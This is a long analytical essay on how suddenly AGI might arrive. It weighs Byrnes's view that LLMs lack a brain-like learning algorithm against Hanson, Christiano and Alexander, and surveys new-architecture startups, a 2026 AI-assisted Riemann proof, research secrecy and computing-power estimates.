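The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The two genomes differ in about 35 million single letters. A list of those differences, with their positions, would fit in a few tens of megabytes, and most of them probably do nothing. Yet only humans invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes adds that one brain design did all this without modification, although it had little to do with life on the African savannah.

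AI Impacts reviewed this argument, under the name "hominid variation", as a possible reason to expect a jump in AI. If a small evolutionary change near the human level brought a very large gain in success, a small advance in AI might do the same. A related argument, "brain scaling", is that the gain came from brain size. The human brain is about three times as big as a chimpanzee's, so AI might get disproportionately better with more hardware.

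AI Impacts answers that evolution selected for prospering physically and socially in the short term, not for science or rocketry, and early humans may not have been unusually far ahead of other hominids at prospering in this way. If evolution had selected for what people now do well, it could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that did those things somewhat worse. AI developers do select for the abilities they want, so they should see the mediocre versions first. If adding hardware, the counterpart of a larger brain, were a cheap way to get large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it. A jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, such as through the discovery of the right algorithm.

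AI Impacts judged both arguments weak but thought they might be salvageable. They wanted to know whether individual people are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, whether evolution could have been selecting for those abilities, perhaps indirectly, and how much of human success comes from sharing innovations rather than from individual ability.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks sharing explains most of it. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people rely on know-how that has accumulated over many generations and that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without the preparation that makes it safe. Henrich also cites tests in which two-year-olds did about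 as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from others.

The dates fit Henrich's account. Our species is about 300,000 years old and began farming about 12,000 years ago, so for 96 percent of its history, people with the same brain design did not farm. That design made farming and science possible, but developing them also took a long time and many people.

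If Henrich is right, much of what sets people apart is a talent for copying, and LLMs are very good at copying. Byrnes would reply that copying can't explain everything, because someone first had to invent what others copied. His example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created when nobody around them used a language they could learn. He predicts that an LLM trained on data with no grammatical language would never produce any. The children created the language together, and later arrivals developed what earlier ones had begun, so the case is also a good example of culture accumulating, though it still shows that people can add to what they copy.

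Another problem with using chimpanzees as evidence for one missing idea is that their cortex is built on much the same plan as ours. If the cortex's algorithm is the missing idea, chimpanzees have it too, so it isn't what separates them from us. The comparison then shows how much a bigger brain or better social learning can add once the algorithm is in place. That would support Byrnes's separate claim that little work lies between the first impressive system and superintelligence. If the missing idea is instead something only humans have, the uniformity of the cortex is no longer evidence for it.

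### One algorithm or many tools

Hanson doubts that intelligence has a core to find. To him, "intelligence" summarizes how well something does on a great many mental tasks, much as "better" sums up many unrelated virtues. He sees no more reason to expect a general theory of intelligence than a general theory of betterness that would improve cars, soup and marriages. He thinks minds get better by acquiring many small tools and a great deal of knowledge. He has also pointed out that citations are concentrated in a few papers to about the same degree across academic fields, so there's no sign that AI depends on rare giant insights more than other fields do.

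AI Impacts call the opposite view "one algorithm". Evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly, and some people can imagine that the mental moves needed for Go would be nearly enough for a large class of other intellectual work. If a valuable technology is also simple, people might discover it in one step and make a huge gain at once. AI Impacts found this argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument would persuade them if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps. They also note that deep learning, the family of methods behind LLMs, might already be the one algorithm. In that case, the remaining work would mostly be on hardware and adjustments, and progress would normally be gradual.

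LLMs don't fit either side's view well. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a computer. He was right that an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but LLMs learned it with one general method, and nobody had to build separate tools for translating, programming and answering legal questions. This counts against Hanson's view of what programmers must write, though a trained network may well contain thousands of small tools that it learned by itself. LLMs don't help Byrnes's case much either, because he thinks the simple method that worked is the wrong one.

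Evolution may offer another reason to expect many parts. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and keeps only the useful ones, so the brain's method must consist of many innovations, each useful when it appeared. If so, AI researchers should be able to benefit from some of them before finding the rest. The commenter admitted that one step might still account for most of the value.

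Byrnes answered that a partial version would work, but would do nothing impressive that LLMs can't until it had nearly all the essential parts. He also doesn't expect developers to gain much by adding parts of the brain's method to LLMs, because they already know about the parts outside the cortex, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and use them where they help.

Another commenter compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers built a series of cruder working machines before it, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The commenter also suggested that rats might already have all the fundamental insights. To get from rats to people, evolution had to supply extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer, while a programmer could just change a number and buy more chips.

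These replies weaken the objection. A step that helped an early mammal find food needn't be useful to a software company. But the steam engine comparison works only if researchers are copying a finished design and already have its other pieces. Researchers who design as they go would need each version to work well enough to justify the next, as evolution did.

AI Impacts considered another reason for a jump, which they call "starting high", where a new kind of thing scores well on some measure from the outset. The first aeroplane, for example, was already 40 feet wide. AGI might likewise have a large effect on society from the start, especially if half-finished versions are as useless as half a word processor. The counterargument is that people will already have been pursuing anything important by other means. If a new ability of AGI revolutionised the economy, it would also affect older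 measures, such as how much profit a given amount of resources can generate, and those measures rarely jump. Humans are also general intelligences of a limited kind, and they didn't become vastly more intelligent as soon as they appeared. AI Impacts think it unlikely that any technology starts high on a measure people care about, and see no special reason why AGI would.

### Why imitation might have a ceiling

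The main argument that LLMs lack something is that they rely on imitation. A person who hears something baffling is more likely to say "huh?" and try to make sense of it than to start repeating it. Byrnes thinks that imitation quickly gives LLMs most of what people know, but that it's unclear how to make them much better after that.

One objection is that LLMs no longer learn only by imitation. Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), or learning from reward, in which LLMs attempt problems whose answers a program can check and their weights are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. Byrnes replies in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that this extra training is significant, but that imitation contributes far more to what LLMs can do.

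He illustrates the difference with a made-up example. Suppose a random string of text has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of solving some problem. Imitation raises this to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 percent. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit:

- imitation: log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits
- reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 ÷ 10⁻³) ≈ 10 bits

Byrnes also has some evidence. In one experiment, models without the extra training, given up to about a thousand tries, could generally solve the same problems as models with it. LLMs also still reason in fairly readable language, though reward alone would do little to encourage this. He warns that the experiments are old and used weaker open models, and he cites another paper that reports the opposite result.

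But counting bits is a poor way to judge what a system can do. If a task takes 20 steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time will finish it about once in 10²⁰ attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish it in 36 percent of attempts. Byrnes uses nearly the same example to argue that reinforcement learning may only make models more reliable, without giving them new ways to solve problems. That may be so, but the added reliability still lets a model complete tasks it would otherwise almost never finish. Byrnes also accepts that reinforcement learning can, in principle, create a great deal of new knowledge, because DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human play at chess and Go within days without copying any of it. He doesn't think reinforcement learning does this in LLMs today.

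Byrnes's more fundamental argument is about continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Most LLMs stop changing when training ends, and in a new conversation they remember nothing of the last one unless other software supplies it. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes uses the term to mean the ability to build new ways of thinking on top of other new ones. He complains that people instead treat it as a problem of losing information, which longer inputs or better notes could fix. He thinks a country's worth of human geniuses sealed inside a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would come out with whole new sciences, but he doesn't believe that LLMs with fixed weights would.

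He argues that a model can't gain this ability by imitating something that has it. Suppose developers train a transformer to imitate another program as that program learns an Atari game over a million steps, and then freeze the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce what the program does by changing its weights, without changing its own. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could infer the program's learning algorithm and run it, but a real transformer can't, although it may manage a few steps.

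Byrnes proposes training an LLM on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks as part of its input. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. The concepts build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrices first. But an LLM produces each token, or piece of text, by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, and its weights don't change between tokens. Byrnes therefore thinks that it would have to make sense of the textbooks from scratch for every token, and that they would be gobbledygook to it. He thinks its own notes wouldn't help, because it would have the same trouble understanding them.

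One commenter disputes this last point. When a model writes down a conclusion, its early layers can use what its late layers computed, so the number of layers no longer limits how far it can build on its own conclusions. With enough reinforcement learning, a model might learn to write explanations well suited to itself. The commenter agrees that current models are bad at this, but thinks that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as reinventing linear algebra. Another reader found Byrnes's argument convincing, saying that compressing years of learning into so few steps would be hopelessly inefficient.

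Even if Byrnes is right, his conclusion applies only to models whose weights stay fixed. Developers might instead keep retraining an LLM on what it has just worked out. He doubts that this would succeed but doesn't argue the point there, and he says readers shouldn't infer that LLMs can't reach superintelligence. The missing idea might then be a practical way to update weights without damaging what the model already knows, which would depart much less from LLMs than the algorithm of the cortex would.

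Other people who think LLMs lack something disagree about what it is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says that LLMs are about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He wants agents that learn continually from their own experience, and he considers the tendency of new learning to erase old learning "totally curable". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), emphasises how much data LLMs need and doubts that this has improved much in recent years. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) disputes that the gap between humans and LLMs shows that better algorithms remain to be found. Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with the training of a self-driving car, because the teenager also brings years of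 other experience. The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the difference may come from training, and would train extremely large networks in big, fast steps on small but varied datasets. These ideas might all be aspects of one discovery, but if Sutton's estimate is roughly right, several separate discoveries could be missing.

### What LLMs could do by late 2026

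The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky says people could previously wonder whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but the Riemann hypothesis was the problem they had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods to work for anything a developer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI.

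The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks people have misread the result. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that the AI could have done it alone. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't generalise to much else. But Claude also writes software and essays, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Marcus's stronger argument is that the AI relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. No such resource exists for medicine or business. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other AI-assisted results from the same ten days, including candidate theories in physics, but notes that people still chose the problems and supplied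 the initial strategies.

Byrnes cares most about whether LLMs are creating new concepts. In July, he observed that mathematicians could quickly understand AI results within their existing frameworks, which he compared to learning a stranger's name rather than spending years learning a new field. He was thinking mainly of an AI result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. His comparison fits the Riemann proof less well, since that proof is 250,000 pages long by Marcus's figure. Two days after the announcement, Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that AI proofs like this one give people no insight. But that could be because the proof has no new ideas or because nobody has found them yet, and these explanations would support opposite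 answers to whether LLMs are creating new concepts.

The proof hasn't changed Byrnes's basic position. On 4 December, in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) again described the brain's algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs", in a passage he had carried over from the previous year with minor updates. In the July discussion, he repeated his opinion that LLMs will never match people at figuring things out over long periods, but admitted that he finds it hard to turn this into predictions about what LLMs will be unable to do. He is confident that they won't advance science by centuries and colonise the galaxy, but a great deal could happen before anyone could check that. The linear algebra experiment, which nobody had run when Byrnes described it, would be a much earlier test.

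## Who might find a new architecture, and when

One objection is that if an idea could turn today's AI into AGI, somebody would surely have found it by now. Such an idea would be worth more than almost any other discovery, tens of thousands of researchers work on AI, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. Byrnes, who associates this objection with Christiano, admits in *Foom & Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with a huge potential for profit.

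### Why nobody might have found it yet

Christiano thinks it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that more people do the work when there is more to gain. The more people have already searched an area, the more confident he is that doing much better will take many further contributions. He thinks this holds especially strongly in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. The first aeroplanes were nearly worthless, so hardly anyone was working on them, and the Wright brothers could get ahead of everybody else. Aeroplanes became important only after an industry had spent decades improving them.

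Byrnes answers with exceptions. People had wheels and suitcases for a long time before they combined them. In 2025 baseball players took up the "torpedo bat", which has more of its wood where the ball usually hits, and which any bat maker could have made decades earlier. Bitcoin appeared in 2009, although its main ingredients existed in the 1990s. Researchers were confused about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework for drawing their assumptions as arrows between variables.

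Several of these examples fit Christiano's view as well as Byrnes's. Byrnes needs a case in which many people were already working on the problem and success brought a huge, immediate reward. Few people were trying to improve suitcases, and adding wheels had little effect beyond luggage. Bitcoin was almost worthless in its first year and took more than a decade, and a large industry, to reach a total value of a trillion dollars. Causal inference is a closer match, since able people had worked on it for a long time, but nobody stood to make a fortune from it. Byrnes's closest example is the nuclear chain reaction, which he qualifies with "arguably". It wasn't possible until people understood nuclear physics, and he suggests that AI may also depend on an understanding we don't yet have.

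The objection also assumes that people are looking for AGI in the right place. Investors can only bid up opportunities they know about, and how hard AGI is to build depends on how intelligence works, not on how many people want to profit from it. Most of the people and money in AI go into LLMs, and in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid risky alternatives for as long as LLMs keep improving. There may therefore be much less competition to find the missing idea than there is in AI as a whole. But there is some, because neuroscientists and AI researchers, as Byrnes himself points out, have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns.

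### What the Riemann proof does to the analogy

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite the prize money. He imagined a critic saying that companies would surely have proved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it for a decade, as they had on AI. He answered that they might have, but not necessarily. He also argued that a hard problem can have a simple solution, because many proofs that look elegant afterwards took a great deal of work to discover.

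Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Mowshowitz quotes much of Alpöge's statement, which includes a timeline from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November.

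This helps Byrnes in one respect, because a long record of failure by very able people turned out to be poor evidence that success was far away. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, and as recently as July forecasters on Metaculus projected a proof in the 2040s.

In other respects it weakens his argument. A leading company solved this problem once AI companies applied their best models to famous problems, much as his imaginary critic would have predicted, and the timeline begins with a rival's published result. The proof also doesn't look simple so far. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a number theorist's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, nobody could have found it in 1960 through cleverness alone. But Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, probably soon,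 so there may still be a short proof that everyone had missed.

The analogy with mathematics is weak because the mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove and could check by computer whether they had succeeded. Nobody can write a specification like that for AGI.

### The people who are looking

Byrnes expects the new design to come from researchers playing with toy models, but the best-known people looking for one are well funded. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes several who left leading AI companies because they thought LLMs lacked something fundamental, though they disagree about what is missing.

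Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs lack a good world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the effects of its actions. His design, called JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and makes its predictions at that level, instead of predicting every word or pixel. A second part of the system would take actions and learn from the results. At Meta, a robot using a version of JEPA moved objects it hadn't seen before on command. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and has no plans for revenue.

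Research on whether LLMs form world models has given mixed results. When researchers trained a small GPT model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, it developed an internal representation of the board. Other researchers trained transformers on driving directions in New York City. The transformers learned to give nearly flawless directions, but the map of the city implied by their output contained impossible streets. LeCun's supporters can cite the second result, but the systems they favor are still at an early stage. The head of Odyssey, another startup that builds world models, compares current ones to GPT-2, an LLM from 2019. World models also need video of everyday activities, which is scarcer than text, so startups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook and do the laundry.

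David Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning and worked on AlphaZero. He wants to apply AlphaZero's approach to everything, with systems that learn from their own experience and never imitate human data. He raised more than $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, in April 2026. His plan is probably the closest of these to what Byrnes fears. AlphaZero is the main evidence that the plan could work, but games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and Ineffable has no product yet.

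Silver studied under Richard Sutton, who also wants systems to learn from experience but puts more emphasis on learning that never stops. Sutton co-wrote *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), which reported that standard networks gradually lose their ability to learn when they face a long series of new tasks. He and his colleagues largely prevented this by continually resetting a few little-used units. This is a real advance on one component of a continual learner, but it is still far from a system that can compete with LLMs.

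François Chollet, who spent years at Google, thinks the missing part is a way to write small programs on the spot. A neural network needs many examples to learn a pattern, whereas a short program that fits three examples may also fit all the others. But there are far too many possible programs to try them all. Ndea, the company he co-founded in January 2025, aims to use neural networks to choose which ones to try first. In 2019 he published a set of coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test how well a system handles problems unlike those it has seen. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an LLM with extra training in reasoning, solved 76 percent, which Chollet acknowledged as a genuine advance. He has since produced harder versions of the test.

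Unreasonable Labs also combines LLMs with explicit symbols and rules. Its founder, Yuan Cao, compares an LLM to a net that always has some holes, however densely you weave it. The company's showpiece was a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude, which produced something similar. The result seemed passable to them, though they admitted they were not experts. Scientists had been publishing papers about such structures for decades. The episode illustrates how hard it is to show that a new approach can do something LLMs can't.

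Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said AI had returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". He said the most fundamental problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He had ideas about why, but said he wasn't free to discuss them. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. His company has raised about $3 billion and has published no results that would let outsiders judge his ideas.

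### What the large laboratories think

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas needed for AGI are still missing. OpenAI's leaders don't seem united on the question. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Big Technology that the debate about text models was over and that "it is going to go to AGI". But in June 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. His job is to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer.

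Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet on another architecture improving on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the networks researchers mostly used for text before 2017. He was talking to students when someone asked which area of AI was as undervalued as OpenAI had been in 2016. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

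Marcus reads too much into Altman's remark. Altman said that a better architecture probably exists, which would interest a student looking for a research project, not that AGI requires one. Dubach argues in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Altman is probably right, because researchers have proved that some of the transformer's weaknesses are inherent in its design. One such proof concerns attention, the step in which the model compares each token with all the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a thousand tokens need about a million comparisons and a million tokens need about a trillion. That is a good reason to look for a design that needs less computation, but it limits what transformers can do with a given amount of computation, not how intelligent they can become.

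Researchers outside the companies have been more sceptical of LLMs. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics, and they answered before the last year and a half of progress. They also weren't asked how much would have to change, so someone who thought LLMs needed better memory could have given the same answer as someone who thought the field had to start again.

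### Alexander's estimate of the date

Alexander wrote *New Paradigms Won't Save You* for people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. He tries to show that the second belief doesn't follow from the first. He lists the main advances that led to today's LLMs:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer in 2017
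- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024

He thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. So a new architecture for AGI would be an advance about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

To date the next one, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. Suppose the last advance came T years ago, and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between it and the next one. The wait will be longer than t years only if the present falls within the first T/(T + t) of the gap, so

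P(wait > t) = T/(T + t)

If the last advance is T years old, the probability that the next one has not yet come falls to 3/4 at t = T/3, so there is a 25 percent chance that it comes by then. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, which gives a 25 percent chance of another advance like it within 3 years. Deep learning was sixteen years old, which gives the same chance within 5.3 years. Alexander points out that these dates are about as soon as those predicted by people who expect LLMs to reach AGI by themselves.

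The later dates from the same formula are much less alarming, and everything depends on which past event a forecaster chooses:

| Last comparable advance | T | 25% chance within | Even odds within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
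| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Byrnes would object to Alexander's choice. He thinks the brain's learning algorithm is very different from anything in use, so he might pick the 1967 row or say that nothing on the list is comparable. The list was also drawn up in hindsight, and it omits backpropagation, the method for adjusting the weights of networks with several layers, which became popular in 1986, and the LSTM of 1997. With those included, discovery doesn't seem to speed up as dramatically after 2010.

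The estimate uses a single observation, the time since one event. The memoryless model gives the same formula if a forecaster starts without knowing even the order of magnitude of the yearly chance, then learns that one advance happened T years ago and none has happened since. The formula expresses near-total ignorance, and events can hardly refute it. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 advance, it would have given even odds of another by 1985. The next advance, deep learning, didn't come until 2010, but the formula had allowed a 21 percent chance of waiting that long. Alexander thinks the true wait will be shorter than the estimate, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will soon add to it. He might be right, but good ideas also get harder to find, and he offers only a general impression that the two effects usually cancel out.

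The formula also estimates when the next big advance of any kind will arrive, which may not be the one AGI requires. If someone invents a design next year that makes LLMs ten times cheaper, it might well be as important as the transformer without adding whatever Byrnes thinks is missing.

Even so, Alexander has shown that "AGI needs a new paradigm" doesn't imply "AGI is decades away". Byrnes agrees. In 2025 he guessed 5 to 25 years, based on his impression of how far researchers had got and how fast they were moving. He defends the near end by noting that going from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 took only five years, even though people had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts. For the far end, he says only that 2050 isn't distant enough to rule out. His range is rather confident compared with Lindy's law, which with T = 9 puts only 38 percent of the probability between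 5 and 25 years, with 36 percent before that and 26 percent after.

### Whether scaling would simply resume

Alexander's other claim matters more to whether AGI could arrive suddenly. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try out proposals they already have. He then expects one of them to work and scaling to "continue from wherever it left off". The path from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, which the laboratories have now done.

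Some evidence supports the first half of this. The laboratories already have alternative architectures and have hired people to look for more. They did so without waiting for LLMs to fail, though he thought they would wait. But money and chips can't guarantee that one of the proposals is right. If none is, progress might stall for years.

It's also unclear why the new curve should start where the old one ended. A new method usually begins well below the best existing one, as world models have, and developers switch when it overtakes the old one. If it then improves at the same rate as the old method did, Alexander's smooth trend continues. But the old rate came from how LLMs convert data and computing power into ability, and a system that learned differently would have its own rate. Byrnes expects that rate to be far higher. Alexander's only argument against this is that earlier changes of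 method let scaling continue, but only two or three of those changes happened while anyone was measuring the trend.

### Whether AI will find it first

People who expect LLMs to take over AI research often say that LLMs will discover their own successor. Byrnes expects LLMs to help, but only in the way that PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks) and Google have helped. He adds that being wrong about this would matter little to him, because he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

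Computers have been designing neural networks for about a decade. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a program that repeatedly mutated the transformer and kept the versions that translated text best. At a small size, the evolved architecture matched the original's quality with about 38 percent fewer parameters. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar program that started with only basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them, which dated from the 1980s. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses LLMs to propose changes to code, sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent and cut the total training time by 1 percent.

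These are useful improvements or rediscoveries, not new paradigms. Such a search also needs a quick way to score each candidate. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to do nothing impressive until nearly all of its parts are in place, so a program that keeps whatever scores best would discard the half-finished versions. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (2025) argues that research within the LLM paradigm has clear measures of success, such as benchmark scores, so LLMs may be able to automate it without any real originality. They would then quickly reach the end of that paradigm, but the author thinks that end point is not AGI.

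Recent LLMs do more than mutate and score. In July 2026, The Information reported that an OpenAI researcher rated the company's GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research. This is an employee's opinion of the company's own product, but the comparison suggests that the model contributes more to research than a software tool like PyTorch does. Still, interns usually work on questions that somebody else has chosen, and finding a new paradigm may depend mostly on asking a question that nobody has thought of.

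Alpöge says he steered the Riemann proof to the right setting, by analogy with a simpler problem where two different ideas had combined. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a construction that links copies of one mathematical operation in a chain. Claude proposed making the chain's length grow with the size of the problem, which he expects will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge works for Anthropic, which has an interest in this story, but he is also giving Claude much of the credit for the most famous result of his career. A sceptic could still point to the months of expert guidance, but that objection is weaker for the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta report that Torres summarises.

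Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, takes a position in between. He told Transformer that LLMs needn't be able to learn continually to invent a system that can, since an AI good enough to be a researcher might invent one as part of its work. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for LLMs to move beyond their own paradigm. No result has contradicted him yet, although evidence from 2026 makes Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch look out of date.

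If LLMs discover the new architecture, it will probably happen at a company with the best models and enough chips to run thousands of copies. Such a company wouldn't be the obscure group in Byrnes's scenario, but its discovery could still surprise outsiders, because these companies keep their best research to themselves.

### Surprise caused by secrecy

An event can surprise the public even when the people behind it have expected it for months. The Riemann proof is a mild example. According to Alpöge's timeline, the general version was finished on 16 November, and the public heard four days later. He said in his statement that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Outsiders could have read about OpenAI's result in October, but few understood where it was leading. Mowshowitz reports that when someone asked Claude for the chance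 of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent. Claude later acknowledged that its biggest mistake was not considering whether the person was asking because a proof already existed.

Companies could hide a new architecture for much longer. A mathematician has to publish a proof to get the credit, but a company can profit from a better algorithm without explaining it, and Sutskever already declines to discuss his ideas. Byrnes's researchers, by contrast, publish everything, but hardly anyone cares enough to notice. Even they might have no product on the market when the decisive results came. If their experiments are cheap, they won't need revenue to pay for them, and their engineers would do better to improve the system than to prepare a product. They might also hold back a product because they worry about safety, or about how to treat an AI that works like a brain.

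Secret research leaves traces that outsiders can notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred a bomb project, and wrote to Stalin about it. Journalists also uncover secret work at AI companies. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a promising new method called Q*, ten months before the company released its first reasoning model. Readers learned that something was coming, but not how good it would be. Today, outsiders can see that investors have put billions of dollars into alternatives to LLMs and that OpenAI has hired Shazeer. These signs are weak, because people also fund and hire for projects that fail.

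A well-informed insider would have much better evidence than any of this, so a secret project could surprise the world and still be predictable in principle. But in Byrnes's most extreme case, where a single training run takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week, even the developers would have no more warning than anyone else.

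## How much computing power and further research the new system would need

If a new design needed chips that nobody had built, or years of work by thousands of engineers, people would see it improve gradually, as they have with LLMs, rather than in a sudden jump. Byrnes expects it to need neither, and he gives numerical estimates of the computing power and research it would require.

### The chips already built

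A hardware overhang exists when the world has more chips than a new method needs. LLM developers have usually had to build bigger data centres to train bigger models, and building them gave outsiders some notice. With an overhang, a new algorithm could run on existing chips almost at once. Suppose an AGI working at human speed needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the peak speed of one H100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could then run 100,000 copies as soon as somebody had trained the first.

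Until someone makes the discovery, the overhang grows as factories produce more chips. In 2023 Sam Altman gave this as a reason to want AGI sooner, because a smaller overhang would probably mean a slower takeoff. Byrnes replied to this argument in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thinks one gaming PC would be enough to run an AGI. If he is right, the overhang has been enormous for years, and building AGI sooner can't prevent it.

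### A lifetime of brain computation

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a report on how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. One of his methods counts signals passing through synapses, the junctions between neurons. He allowed for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying between 0.1 and 1 signal per second, and for 1 to 100 FLOP per signal:

- low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP per second
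- high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The middle of this range, in powers of ten, is 10¹⁵, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain that learns for thirty years at this rate performs

9.5 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-4 took 20 times as much. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took around 500 times as much, or 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to outside estimates.

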